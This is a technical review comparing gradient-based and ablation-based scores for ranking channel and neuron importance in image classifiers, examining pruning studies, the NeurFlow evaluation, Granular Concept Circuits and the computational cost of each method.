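Molchanov and colleagues report a correlation above 0.93 for all three networks, but they calculate it over all layers together, which can inflate it. If some layers matter much more than others, a score that identifies those layers will do well without ranking the channels inside them. The last row shows how large this effect can be. In ResNet-101, the size of the batch-normalisation scale γ, which involves no gradient or images, has a correlation of 0.405 within layers and 0.807 across them. For a tool that shows the top channels of one layer, the relevant correlations are those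 within layers, which are still very good at 0.85 to 0.97.

Molchanov and colleagues also computed the ablation effects on test images. The two ablation rankings had a correlation of 0.9567, and using the test images changed the correlations in the table by 0.04 on average without changing the order of the methods. By the reliability formula, a perfect importance score measured on separate images would have a correlation of about 0.98 with the ablation ranking. Several of the pooled results are close to this maximum, so the differences between them mean little. Reliability may be lower within a single layer, because the channels being ranked have similar effects.

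#### Why the older score did badly

Within layers, the 2016 score does worse here than weight norm in all three networks. This is surprising because the gate's gradient equals gradient × activation summed over positions, provided both refer to the same point in the network. Dividing by the number of positions can't explain the result, since it only affects rankings that mix layers.

An experiment on ResNet-18, a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, suggests that the older score's correlation is low because of where it is measured. When Molchanov and colleagues moved the gates from after batch normalisation to before it, the correlation fell from 0.955 to 0.275 in the first convolution of the residual blocks, and from 0.924 to 0.295 over all layers. The older score has a correlation of 0.287 over all layers of ResNet-101, which is what one would expect if it also measured the channels before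 batch normalisation.

If the network is in training mode, the average gradient of a gate before batch normalisation can't measure a channel's importance. Batch normalisation divides each channel by its standard deviation in the current batch, so doubling the channel's values leaves the output unchanged. Changing the gate therefore doesn't change the loss, and the gate's gradient is zero however important the channel is (or very nearly zero, because of the small constant that prevents division by zero). The gradients for single images need not be zero, because they cancel only over the batch. This would explain why, with the gate in the same place, squaring each image's gradient before averaging gave a much better correlation of 0.642.

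The same argument helps to explain why summing weight × gradient over a large group of parameters before squaring failed, which Molchanov and colleagues blamed on average gradients that approach zero at the end of training. For a kernel followed by batch normalisation in training mode, there is a simpler cause. Multiplying all its weights by *c* leaves the loss unchanged, so the derivative of the loss with respect to *c* at *c* = 1 is

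Σᵢ *w*ᵢ·*g*ᵢ = 0

where *w*ᵢ are the weights and *g*ᵢ their gradients. The sum is zero at every stage of training, not only at the end. Squaring each product before summing avoids the cancellation, but it no longer estimates the effect of removing the whole channel. The third row of the table shows the cost. Placing the gate after batch normalisation solves the problem without giving up the sum.

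The ResNet-18 experiment also included a second-order version of the gate score. It raised the correlation over all layers from 0.924 to 0.957 but took much more computation, and Molchanov and colleagues dropped it for the ImageNet networks. The study is strong evidence that a first-order gradient score beats weight norm and similar heuristics. It did not include IG or conductance, so it does not show whether the score beats methods that integrate along a path.

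### Whether agreement falls during training

Results from Prakash and colleagues seem to conflict with these high correlations. They measured how closely several scores follow the drop in accuracy after removing each filter from a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Early in training, the 2016 score's correlation with this drop was around 0.73, about what Molchanov and colleagues had found, but it fell considerably as the network converged. By the end of training, Prakash and colleagues' own score, based on the overlap between filters' weights, agreed best with ablation.

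They attribute the decline to the fact that a filter that has already learned a useful feature no longer contributes to the network's error. Its loss gradient is therefore small, which makes the product of gradient and activation small even when the activation is large. This can happen, but only if the gradients of important filters shrink more than those of other filters. If all gradients shrank by the same factor, the ranking would not change.

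Convergence can't be the whole explanation. The VGG-16 network that Molchanov and colleagues trained on bird images had a training loss of only 0.0046, but the correlation within its layers was still 0.73. The ImageNet networks of 2019 were also fully trained.

Part of the difference may arise because Prakash and colleagues measured accuracy, while the score estimates a change in loss. If the network classifies an image by a wide margin, removing a filter can change the loss without changing the prediction. The decline is less worrying for a tool that explains a class logit, because training does not push the logit's gradient towards zero.

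### Selecting sets of neurons by contribution

A list of neurons can also be used to extract the part of a network that handles one image. Khakzar and colleagues compared two ways of doing this in VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Pruning methods search for a small set of neurons that reproduces the network's output. Contribution methods keep the neurons with the highest scores, which they computed by either gradient × activation or IG from zero with 50 steps.

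Most of the neurons that their deliberately perverse pruning method kept had been inactive on the original photograph. A published pruning method, run with its usual starting values, kept 10% of the network's neurons, and about 8% of those had also been inactive. They argue that such a set can give the right output without reflecting how the network processed the photograph, and that contribution is the better criterion.

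The argument is convincing, but the measure can't distinguish between contribution scores. Gradient × activation and IG from zero both give inactive neurons a score of zero, so neither method would select one if enough other neurons score above zero. Ranking neurons by activation alone would also pass this test, even though its correlation with ablation in GoogLeNet is 0.07.

Khakzar and colleagues therefore added indirect checks. For a photograph of a bird, they took the neuron that each method ranked highest in the last convolutional layer and generated images that strongly activate it. The top neuron for both contribution methods responds to the bird's eye, while the top neurons for most of the pruning methods were unrelated to the picture. They also used the selected neurons to produce pixel heatmaps, removed the highlighted pixels and retrained the network. The heatmaps from gradient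 × activation and IG did equally well, and both did much better than the same methods applied directly to pixels.

The neurons selected by the two methods overlapped increasingly towards the last layers, so most of the disagreement came from early ones. Integrating along a path therefore adds little to a tool for late layers. Khakzar and colleagues did not correlate the scores with ablation effects, so their results don't show which method is more accurate in the early layers, where the choice matters.

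Lundstrom and colleagues tested whether neuron scores can target one part of a picture. In a photograph of a fireboat, they ranked neurons by their contribution to the attribution either inside a box around part of the image or over the whole image. They then removed the top 1% under each ranking and recomputed IG on the pixels. Removing neurons by the whole-image ranking scattered the attribution and weakened its focus on the leftmost water jets. Removing them by the box ranking kept that focus, but made the total attribution inside the box more negative and the total outside it more positive. So the ranking depends on the chosen region. However, the experiment used only one photograph, so it illustrates the method rather than tests its accuracy. It also used the same family of methods to rank the neurons and to measure the result.

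### Random sets of filters

The broadest comparison of neuron scores for the correct class is the 2024 study by Shah and colleagues. They removed random sets of filters from a ResNet-50 and found that scores fitted by regression predicted the effects better than any gradient method. The fitted scores were also the best predictors at every set size in a ResNet-18 with 2,306 filters, trained on CIFAR-10.

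Two features of the design favour the fitted scores. Shah and colleagues fitted them to the same kind of ablation that they used in the test, with 50,000 random sets for the ResNet-18. They also ablated each filter by setting its weights to zero, which does not silence the channel, because batch normalisation turns the zeros into a constant. Conductance and internal influence don't account for this constant, since they measure what happens as the input changes from a reference to the image. The first-order score in the comparison multiplies each parameter's gradient by the change that the ablation makes to it, so it does estimate the effect of the ablation used in the test. It also did worse than the fitted scores, as did exact single ablations. The mismatch may therefore have made conductance look worse, but it can't explain the whole advantage of the fitted scores.

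### Attribution-guided pruning and newer tests

Pruning remains the main use of neuron scores outside interpretability. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019) uses LRP relevance to choose which filters to remove and retrains the network between removals if necessary. In a ReLU network, LRP relevance under the ε-rule is the same as gradient × activation, so any advantage over that score must come from a different rule.

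*SInGE* (2022) applies the idea of IG to weights. It shrinks a neuron's weights to zero along a path and sums a local pruning score along the way, because a neuron may have large weights and a large gradient at the start yet matter little over the whole path. This is the overshoot problem seen earlier with max(*y* − 1, 0).

More recently, *Interpretability-Aware Pruning for Efficient Medical Image Analysis* (2025) uses LRP and IG, among other methods, to decide which neurons to remove from trained medical-imaging networks. Pruning tests whether the lowest-scoring neurons are safe to delete. Two methods that give the same neurons the lowest scores could do equally well at pruning even if their top 16 neurons were completely different.

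A result from language models puts the methods in a different order. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) removes channels from mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of many subnetworks. It varies only the channel score in the pruning procedure. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pruned model scored 58.2 with activation as the channel score, 51.7 with the plain gradient, 46.3 with activation × gradient, 41.5 with weight × gradient and 25.9 with the weights alone. Activation also came first on a programming test. On a set of science questions, the five channel scores that use activations or gradients gave much closer results, between 38.2 and 40.0.

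This reversal is large, but it doesn't overturn the results for image classifiers. The networks and task differ, and the test measures performance after removing many channels together instead of agreement with single ablations. The earlier finding from VGG-16 may also be relevant. Among the lowest-scoring channels, gradient × activation mostly followed activation, so the gradient may add little when choosing which channels to delete. Because that choice depends on the bottom of a ranking, the language-model result is weak evidence about the top.

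Dhawan's 2026 experiment on a model of the fruit fly's visual system is a closer match in method, because it compared scores directly with single ablations. The first-order score beat IG whenever the score and the ablation assumed the same replacement, which agrees with the GoogLeNet result. This newer work gives no good reason to change the order of the scores for single-channel ablation in image classifiers, but it doesn't confirm that order in current image networks. A 2025 comparison by Cao and colleagues tests several gradient-based scores on channels and ranks IG and Gradient SHAP highest, but it measures importance for a later neuron, not for the predicted class.

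| Study | Target or outcome | What the researchers removed | Measure | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhamdhere and colleagues, GoogLeNet | Logit of the predicted class | One filter at a time | Pearson | Gradient × activation, 0.92 |
| Dhamdhere and colleagues, feature selection | Class label | Nothing | Accuracy of a classifier using ten filters | Conductance, 81.58% |
| Shrikumar and colleagues, second layer | Top logit minus mean logit | 10% of a layer's neurons together | Mean absolute error | Default DeepLIFT, 145.7 |
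| Molchanov and colleagues, 2016, retrained networks | Loss | One channel at a time | Spearman within layers | Gradient × activation, 0.60 to 0.81 |
| Molchanov and colleagues, 2016, AlexNet on ImageNet | Loss | One channel at a time | Spearman within layers | Tie between gradient × activation and optimal brain damage, 0.58 |
| Molchanov and colleagues, 2019 | Loss | One channel at a time | Spearman within layers | First-order gate scores, 0.87 to 0.97 |
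| Prakash and colleagues, after training | Accuracy | One filter at a time | Correlation of ranks | Overlap between filters' weights, 0.58 |
| Khakzar and colleagues | Network's output | All but 10% of neurons | Share of selected neurons that were inactive | Gradient × activation and IG, by construction |
| Shah and colleagues | Correct logit minus highest other logit | Random sets of filters | Pearson | Scores fitted by regression |

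## The NeurFlow test of importance for a later neuron

A score that works well for a class logit may not work well for the activation of a neuron inside the network. Cao and colleagues tested several scores on later neurons while developing NeurFlow. This program explains a class as a tree of neurons, linking each neuron to those in the layer below that matter most to it. IG had the highest correlations, so they built NeurFlow on it. But the test doesn't show why IG did best, and it omits gradient × activation, the score most likely to match it.

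### Describing a neuron by its patches

NeurFlow describes a neuron by the 50 image patches that activate it most strongly. The patches come from photographs that the network assigns to one class, such as *bee*. Cao and colleagues crop each photograph at full, half and quarter size, moving the smaller windows by half their width each time. This gives 1 + 9 + 49 = 59 patches per photograph, so their roughly 2,500 patches correspond to about 42 photographs. Because all the patches come from one class, a neuron that responds to stripes is described by striped bees in one tree and by striped tigers in another.

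An earlier neuron matters to the target neuron if removing it changes this list. Let *V*ₐ be the original 50 patches for target neuron *a*, and *V*ₐ(*S*) the 50 patches that activate it most after the removal of a set *S* of earlier neurons. The overlap loss is

*L*(*S*, *a*) = |*V*ₐ(*S*) ∩ *V*ₐ| / |*V*ₐ|

where the bars count patches. If 38 of the 50 patches stay on the list, *L* is 0.76. Despite its name, a low loss means that the removal did a lot of damage. NeurFlow aims for the set of at most τ neurons with the lowest *L*, and approximates it by taking the τ neurons with the highest absolute IG scores. Cao and colleagues define the score of neuron *s* as

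*T*(*a*, *s*) = Σᵥ Σₓ,ᵧ *x* · (1/*N*) Σₙ₌₁ᴺ ∂*y*((*n*/*N*)*x*)/∂*x*

where *v* runs over the 50 patches, *x* over the activations in the map of *s*, and *y* over those in the target's map. By default they use *N* = 50 steps and keep τ = 16 neurons.

The formula adds up signed contributions before taking the absolute value, which is the right order for estimating the effect of removing a whole channel. Its path starts from zero, so it matches an ablation that sets neurons to zero. However, summing over *y* makes the target the sum of the later neuron's map, and the paper doesn't specify how it reduces that map to one number when ranking patches. If it uses the maximum, the patch ranking is based on a different quantity from the importance score.

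### The main test

Cao and colleagues ran the test on ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet with ImageNet photographs. They chose ten target neurons from ten different classes and removed random sets of 1 to 50 neurons from the preceding layer, 500 sets for each target. They then correlated *L* with the sum of the absolute IG scores of the neurons in each set and averaged the correlations over the targets.

For single neurons, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer of both networks and almost perfect in several layers of ResNet-50. It fell as the sets grew, although NeurFlow describes it as high for every τ below 50 and calls the decline acceptable because the method keeps only a few neurons per target. The reported correlations are presumably absolute values, since *L* falls when damage rises and a good score should therefore correlate negatively with it.

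The description doesn't make clear whether 500 sets were tested at each set size or across all sizes combined. If 500 sets were divided evenly among 50 sizes, the average correlation at each size would have a standard error of about 0.1 when the true correlation is zero, and small bumps in the curve would be indistinguishable from noise.

Neither the preprint nor the ICLR version specifies whether the correlation is Pearson's, Spearman's or Kendall's. This could matter a lot in ResNet-50, because the test there runs from the output of one residual block to the output of the next. In most blocks, the skip connection adds each channel's previous value to its new one, so a target in channel 25 receives channel 25 of the previous block unchanged, along with whatever the convolutions add. That one channel is likely to have by far the largest score and the largest ablation effect.

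A single outlier of this kind can produce a high Pearson correlation. Suppose 499 neurons have unrelated scores and effects, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the same-numbered channel lies 30 standard deviations above the others on both measures. Pearson's correlation is then 0.64, while Spearman's ρ is almost zero. GoogLeNet has no skip connections and also reached 0.6, so outliers of this kind can't explain the whole result. But they may well explain why the near-perfect correlations occurred only in ResNet-50. Recomputing the correlation without the same-numbered channel would show whether they do, and how well IG ranks the other 15 neurons on a list of 16.

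### Why IG came first

In an appendix, Cao and colleagues repeated the test with six other methods over the last ten layers of each network. They averaged each method's correlations over all values of τ up to 50 and presented the results only as plots.

| Method | What it multiplies the gradient by | Where it takes gradients | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Activation | Along a path from zero | Highest |
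| Gradient SHAP | Change from a random reference | Random points between the reference and the input | Comparable with IG |
| SmoothGrad | Nothing, unless applied to IG | Noisy copies of the input | Below IG |
| LRP | Activation, under the ε-rule | The actual activations | Below IG |
| Guided backpropagation | Nothing | The actual activations, with a changed backward pass | Below IG |
| Saliency | Nothing | The actual activations | Below IG |
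| Knockoffs | Uses no gradients | | Poor |

Unlike saliency, IG averages gradients along a path and multiplies by the activation. The test can't show which difference explains IG's lead because it leaves out gradient × activation, which multiplies by the activation without averaging. The multiplication alone could explain the lead, because saliency can rank inactive neurons near the top.

The path also has few nonlinearities to correct here. A signal passes through at most three ReLUs between two block outputs in ResNet-50, and about two in a GoogLeNet module. The target neuron is also strongly active on its own top patches, so its final ReLU is open where it matters most. Gradient × activation should therefore be close to the effect of removing a single neuron. Its correlation with single ablations was still 0.92 in the GoogLeNet test by Dhamdhere and colleagues, where many more layers lay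 between the filters and the logit.

The comparison with LRP could fill the gap, but Cao and colleagues don't state which LRP rule they used or how they treated batch normalisation. Under the ε-rule, LRP is the same as gradient × activation in a network of this kind, so IG's lead over LRP would be evidence for integrating along the path. If they used a rule that ignores negative contributions, that lead is little evidence about how IG compares with gradient × activation.

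The score is averaged over 50 set sizes τ, and 34 of them are larger than the 16 neurons that NeurFlow keeps by default. This average also favours IG, which is better suited to joint effects than to single ablations.

With only ten targets, small differences between methods aren't trustworthy, so the paper is right to treat IG and Gradient SHAP as comparable.

Knockoffs could be expected to do poorly here, because they aren't designed to rank a whole layer. If Cao and colleagues computed them on the 50 top patches, the method also had far fewer examples than neurons, and the target hardly varied across those examples. The result is a good reason not to use knockoffs for NeurFlow's links, but it isn't evidence that they fail at the task they were designed for.

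### Problems with the overlap loss

IG estimates how much a neuron adds to the target's activation, while the overlap loss measures only changes in which patches activate the target most. The two can differ even when IG is exact. In an example with invented numbers, there are four patches, the list contains the top two, and the target adds up the contributions of the earlier neurons.

| Patch | From neuron J | From neuron K | From the rest | Target | Target without J | Target without K |
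|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The original list holds patches 1 and 2. Over these two patches, J has an IG score of 10 and K has a score of 3. Removing J lowers the activation for every patch by the same amount, so the list is unchanged and *L* stays at 1. Removing K replaces patch 1 with patch 3, and *L* falls to 0.5. IG ranks J first and the overlap loss ranks K first, although IG predicts both changes in activation perfectly.

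A score better suited to this loss would subtract a neuron's average contribution over all patches from its average contribution over the top ones. In the example, J gets 5 − 5 = 0 and K gets 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, which is the right order. Gradient SHAP does something similar if its random references come from other patches, because a neuron with the same activation everywhere then scores zero. Gradient SHAP may therefore have performed about as well as IG partly because it suits this outcome. The paper doesn't state which references it used.

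The loss is also coarse. It has only 51 possible values, and all neurons whose removal leaves the list unchanged tie at 1, however much the removal changes the target's activation. Two unrelated lists of 50 patches out of 2,500 share one patch on average, so *L* can hardly fall below 0.02, and correlations near this floor mean little. If the removal reduces the target's activation to zero on every patch, the new list depends only on how the program sorts ties.

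Overlapping crops add noise to *L*. A bee's head may appear in several neighbouring windows, and swapping one window for another in the list lowers *L* even though a person would see the same thing.

Recording the target's average activation on the original 50 patches alongside the overlap would help with most of these problems. The average doesn't depend on how patches rank against each other, rarely produces ties, and measures what IG estimates. The overlap could then be used only to show whether the description of the neuron has changed.

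### Checks on the selected neurons

Besides the correlations, Cao and colleagues checked the lists of neurons that IG selects. For each of 50 target neurons, they selected 10, 30 or 50 earlier neurons and compared every selection with 100 random sets of the same size. In every case, removing the selected neurons did more damage on average, and the few random sets that did more damage than the selection did so by a negligible margin. Almost any score with some relation to importance would pass this test, because a random set of ten neurons from a layer of 2,048 contains on average only 0.05 neurons from the true top ten.

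The size of the connecting weights is a harder baseline for IG to beat. Earlier work on circuits (networks of linked neurons) ranked neurons by the overall size of their weights to the target. For each of 100 target neurons, Cao and colleagues selected the top 16 neurons under each method, in layers separated by one convolution. Selecting by IG instead of weight size lowered the overlap loss by 0.082 in ResNet-50 and by 0.013 in GoogLeNet. That is about four more overlapping patches out of 50 in ResNet-50 and less than one in GoogLeNet. The gain in GoogLeNet is very small given that IG, unlike weight size, needs images and gradients.

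This comparison can't show a benefit from IG's path either. Only one convolution separates the earlier neurons from the target, so the target's value before its ReLU is a weighted sum of their activations. Wherever the target is active, IG and gradient × activation therefore differ only by a factor shared by all earlier neurons. The gain over ranking by weight size comes almost entirely from including the activations and the signs of the weights.

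The paper comes closest to testing gradient × activation when it compares NeurFlow with NeuronMCT, the version of Khakzar and colleagues' selection method that uses this score. NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT, the knockoff method by Vu and colleagues, both select neurons by their importance to the network's output. Cao and colleagues used lists of equal length for all three methods and averaged the overlap over all layers and ten classes.

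| Methods compared | F1 in ResNet-50 | F1 in GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| NeurFlow and NeuronMCT | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| NeurFlow and NeuCEPT | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT | 0.48 | 0.55 |

NeurFlow and NeuronMCT agree much better with each other than either does with NeuCEPT, even though NeurFlow works down the tree one target neuron at a time. But each list combines the neurons selected for many targets, so the lists can cover much of a layer and overlap substantially by chance. All three agreement values are 0.07 higher in GoogLeNet, which has narrower layers, and this is consistent with chance contributing. The paper doesn't report how much overlap to expect by chance. Agreement between two lists also doesn't show which one is more accurate.

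Cao and colleagues also measured how accuracy on each of 50 classes changed when they removed either the selected neurons or all the others, in one layer or in several at once. Removing the selected neurons lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, most of all in GoogLeNet's layer 5a, where accuracy fell to nearly zero. Keeping only the selected neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping random ones, though the results were unstable with 4 or 8 neurons per target. With 20 or 24, the loss of accuracy was negligible.

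The NeurFlow paper then added 50% more neurons to the selection, the ones NeuronMCT ranked highest. This hardly helped in ResNet-50, but it improved performance by 25% in one GoogLeNet layer, 5b. The paper concludes that the lists are complete if τ is large enough. The result at 5b suggests that 16 neurons per target isn't always enough for GoogLeNet.

The number of patches matters less. Using between 30 and 190 patches instead of 50 changed, on average, at most 2 of the 16 selected neurons.

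In its most practical demonstration, NeurFlow examined photographs that ResNet-50 wrongly labels *bee* and found groups of neurons in the last block that respond to pink petals and green backgrounds. Removing either group changed the prediction from *bee* to another class, while removing random neurons had a negligible effect. In a similar comparison on three classes, removing the groups found by NeuCEPT left the probabilities unchanged for *bald eagle* and *great white shark*, while removing NeurFlow's groups changed them substantially. Both methods could change the prediction for *bee*. These results are not evidence that IG is better than simpler gradient scores, because the logit is linear after ResNet-50's last block, so IG equals gradient × activation exactly.

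### Granular Concept Circuits

A tool can also score links between neurons by ablation, without gradients. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), Kwon, Lee and Choi start from neurons whose activation on one photograph ranks in the top 1% across all images, and work forwards through the network. They set each of these neurons to zero and record how far the activation of every neuron in the next layer falls, ignoring any that rise. The Neuron Sensitivity Score is each fall divided by the sum of all the falls.

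Ablation is practical when working forwards, because a single run with one earlier neuron removed gives the effect on every neuron in the next layer. NeurFlow works backwards from a target neuron, so ablation would need a separate run for each earlier neuron, while a single backward pass gives the gradients needed to score them all.

The Neuron Sensitivity Score also differs from NeurFlow's score because the division makes it measure what share of a neuron's total effect goes to each later neuron. Suppose removing neuron A lowers the target by 2 and the rest of the layer by 18 in total, while removing neuron B lowers the target by 1 and the rest by 1. A's link to the target scores 0.1 and B's scores 0.5, although the target depends more on A. The score is suitable for tracing one neuron's influence forwards, but not for ranking different neurons by their importance to the same target.

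A link must also have an above-average Semantic Flow Score, which is the share of the earlier neuron's top images that are also top images of the later one. Kwon and colleagues added this requirement because strong links sometimes connect seemingly unrelated neurons. However, it can exclude real causes. For example, a detector for curved edges may be vital to a wheel detector but have few wheels among its top images. NeurFlow also ignores neurons that rise, so its circuits contain no inhibitory links.

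Many of the links in their ResNet-50 examples connect a channel to the same-numbered channel in the next block. One circuit contains channel 861 in four successive blocks. Skip connections should produce this pattern, which supports the suspicion that same-numbered channels also dominate the NeurFlow test.

To validate the circuits, Kwon and colleagues removed them from four networks and recorded the average logit over 100 photographs. They compared this average with the averages after removing the same number of neurons at random or from outside the circuits.

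| Removed | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| Circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
| Random neurons | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| Neurons outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |

On average, removing the circuits lowered the logit by 8.60, compared with 2.35 for random neurons. (The paper reports an average of 1.74 for neurons outside the circuits, but the four values in its table average 1.60.) The comparison favors the circuits because they start from very active neurons, while many random neurons are inactive on any given photograph, so setting them to zero does nothing. A fairer control would draw random neurons that are as active as those in the circuits. The test also measures only the class logit, so it shows that the neurons matter to the prediction but doesn't test the links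 between them.

Kwon and colleagues tested the links in the last block of ResNet-50 by removing or adding them in order of Neuron Sensitivity Score. Removing the strongest links first consistently lowered performance. A rival method from 2024, which scores links by gradient × activation, produced slightly steeper curves, so a gradient score did at least as well as one based on actual ablation. This is probably because the rival scores each link by its part in the final decision, while the Neuron Sensitivity Score measures only its effect on the next layer. Kwon and colleagues reply that their method finds many circuits for separate concepts, while the rival finds one for a class.

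The supplement to *Granular Concept Circuits* reports that the logit fell by about the same amount as the percentile used to set the threshold for strong links varied from 60 to 95. Kwon and colleagues had expected a lower percentile to reduce the logit more, and suggest that it didn't because only a small part of the network is active for a given photograph. They recommend a percentile between 90 and 95, which keeps the circuits smaller.

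In the NeurFlow study, 33 people also judged the circuits. On a five-point scale, they rated relevance to the photograph 3.65 and coverage of its different concepts 4.0, and more than 90% found the connections appropriate. People can judge whether two neurons respond to similar things, but not whether one causes the other to respond, so their ratings are evidence that the circuits are readable.

### Channel tests from 2026

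More recent studies of channels in image classifiers have mostly gone back to measuring importance for the class. Melander and colleagues computed contributions to ResNet-50's output with gradient × activation, IG and SmoothGrad. Under all three, contributions were concentrated in fewer positions than activations were, so this finding doesn't depend on which of the three is used. They chose IG with ten steps for the rest of their analysis, which covered all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Their comparison doesn't test how the scores rank channels for a later neuron.

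*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* ranks channels without attribution gradients. It reconstructs an image from each channel and measures the share of the reconstruction's energy that falls within a chosen region, here a cat's tail. With 70% of the channels removed, the class probability was 0.61 when the channels most concentrated in that region were removed first, 0.83 when the order was random, and 0.88 when the least concentrated were removed first. Removing channels in reverse order is a useful addition to a random control, and the NeurFlow test could include it too.

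*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces ranking with a search for a circuit, a set of channels that provably preserves the network's behaviour under very small changes to the image. In one example from a network that recognises traffic signs, the proven circuit had 26 convolutional channels, while a circuit found by sampling had 35 and matched the full network's Grad-CAM heatmap less closely. This guarantee is stronger than a high correlation on random sets, but it applies to the classification and doesn't show which of the 26 channels matters most to any particular neuron.

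## Run time and the choice of method

The time that gradient-based scores save over ablation depends on the width of the layer, the number of targets and how well the program uses the hardware. In a narrow layer, ablating every channel can take less computation than integrated gradients (IG).

### Counting passes

Counting passes gives a first estimate of run time without running any code. The example here uses a layer of 2,048 channels, one target and 50 images. A program runs the part of the network before the layer once per image and stores the activations, so every method below then needs only tail passes, through the rest of the network. A forward tail pass for one image counts as one unit of time, and a backward pass as two.

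| Method | Tail passes per image | Units for 50 images |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | none | 0 |
| Gradient × activation | 1 forward, 1 backward | 150 |
| IG, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 7,500 |
| Exhaustive ablation | 2,048 forward | 102,400 |
| SmoothGrad on 50-step IG, 50 noisy copies | 2,500 forward, 2,500 backward | 375,000 |
| Shapley sampling, 1,000 random orderings | 2,048,000 forward | 102,400,000 |

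IG takes 50 times as long as gradient × activation, and exhaustive ablation takes about 14 times as long as IG. Adding SmoothGrad to IG takes longer than exhaustive ablation, which it is meant to replace, even without counting the extra passes through the earlier layers for each noisy image.

The figure of two units for a backward pass comes from training, where the program computes gradients for both the activations and the weights. Attribution needs only the activation gradients. Turning off the weight gradients brings a backward pass closer to one unit and lowers the total to about 100 for gradient × activation and about 5,000 for IG.

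Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* gives similar counts for the library's methods. The number of samples that pass through the model is images × steps for IG, conductance and internal influence, images × random samples for Gradient SHAP, and images × features for ablation, which needs only forward passes. For the wrapper that implements SmoothGrad, the matrix also multiplies by the number of features, which is correct when it wraps ablation but not when it wraps a gradient method.

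Conductance takes longer than IG on a straight path between activations because every step starts from a different image, so the program also has to rerun the layers before the scored one. Suppose running those earlier layers takes as long as nine tail passes per image, as it might for a late layer. For 50 images and 50 steps, conductance then takes as long as 50 × 50 × (9 + 3), or 30,000, tail passes. IG takes as long as 7,500 tail passes, plus 450 for storing the activations once.

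### Layer width and number of targets

Ablation takes more compute as the number of channels grows, unlike a gradient score. For one image, ablation takes one unit of compute per channel and IG takes three per step, so ablation takes less compute than 50-step IG in any layer with fewer than 150 channels. The first two layers of VGG-16 have 64 channels each. Ablating all 64 channels in one of these layers on 50 images takes 3,200 units, less than half of what 50-step IG takes.

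More targets favour ablation too. One forward pass with a channel removed shows the effect on every class logit at once, whereas a gradient score needs a separate backward pass for each target. If *T* targets share the same 50 images, the costs are

- gradient × activation: 50 × (1 + 2*T*)
- IG with 50 steps: 2,500 × (1 + 2*T*)
- exhaustive ablation: 102,400

With 20 targets, IG costs 102,500 units and has lost its advantage. Gradient × activation stays cheaper up to 1,023 targets.

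These savings disappear if each target has its own images, as in NeurFlow. Measuring NeurFlow's outcome also takes a lot of computation. After each ablation, the program has to run all of the roughly 2,500 patches that Cao and colleagues cut from the photographs of one class to find a target neuron's new top 50. Ablating 2,048 channels therefore takes about 5.12 million passes, while scoring one target by IG takes 7,500 units. But each pass covers only one block of the network, and the results serve every target neuron in the next layer for that class, so ablation would take less computation than IG at about 680 targets.

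### Memory, batches and stored activations

A graphics processor (GPU) works fastest on large batches, but the batch has to fit in its memory. One image's activations in the first stage of ResNet-50 are 256 maps of 56 by 56 numbers, or 3.2 MB at four bytes per number. Fifty images with 50 steps each make 2,500 copies, which take up 8 GB. A backward pass also needs the activations of all the later layers it goes through. Ablation can discard those activations as it runs, so it can use larger batches in the same memory.

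By default, Captum uses 50 steps and puts all steps for all images into one batch. A user who runs out of memory can set a maximum batch size, and the library then processes the steps in chunks. For conductance, each chunk must hold at least two points per image, presumably because the formula needs the change in activation between neighbouring steps.

Storing activations saves the most work when there are many targets, because a program can reuse them for every target above the layer. For conductance, it can store the activations at every step of the image path. For the 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 numbers at the end of ResNet-50, this takes about 1 GB for 50 images.

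### What researchers have measured

Shrikumar and colleagues timed their scores on the digit classifier, using Google's Colab service.

| Score | Run time |
|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 564 s |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 1,083 s |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 15.3 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale in all layers | 13.7 s |
| Gradient × change from reference | 13.8 s |

Ten times as many steps only doubled the time for conductance. In their program, each batch held the interpolation points of a single image. Every batch has a fixed cost for starting the computation and moving data, and ten small pictures of digits leave most of a GPU idle. Going to 100 steps made the batches larger but not more numerous. If run time is a fixed cost plus a constant amount per step, the two measurements imply about 507 seconds of fixed cost and 5.8 seconds per step. (Two points always fit a line, so this is only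 a rough estimate.)

On that estimate, 90% of the time at ten steps was fixed overhead unrelated to integration. Conductance took 41 times as long as the single-gradient score, but without the overhead the ratio would be about four. Shrikumar and colleagues say that better batching would speed up their program. The three fast scores also ran through the DeepLIFT software, while conductance ran through new code. The timings are therefore good evidence that DeepLIFT is fast, but little evidence of how slow conductance has to be.

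Cao and colleagues timed their seven methods on 50 images and averaged the times over the layers of GoogLeNet. They ran all seven on a CPU because their knockoff software doesn't run on a GPU. IG was faster than SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP, which they give as one reason for choosing it. However, they report the times only as a plot and give no sample counts for the two slower methods, so the difference may reflect the settings more than the methods. Gradient SHAP with 50 samples needs as many gradients as IG with 50 steps, but with ten samples it needs a fifth as many. If SmoothGrad averaged IG over several noisy images, its run time had to be IG's multiplied by the number of images.

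Running every method on a CPU is fair to knockoffs, but a tool's users will probably have a GPU, and run times differ greatly between the two. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues timed forward passes on both.

| Network | Hardware | Images per batch | Time per batch | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPU | 16 | 226.4 ms | 14.2 ms |
| AlexNet | GPU | 16 | 4.8 ms | 0.30 ms |
| AlexNet | GPU | 512 | 88.3 ms | 0.17 ms |
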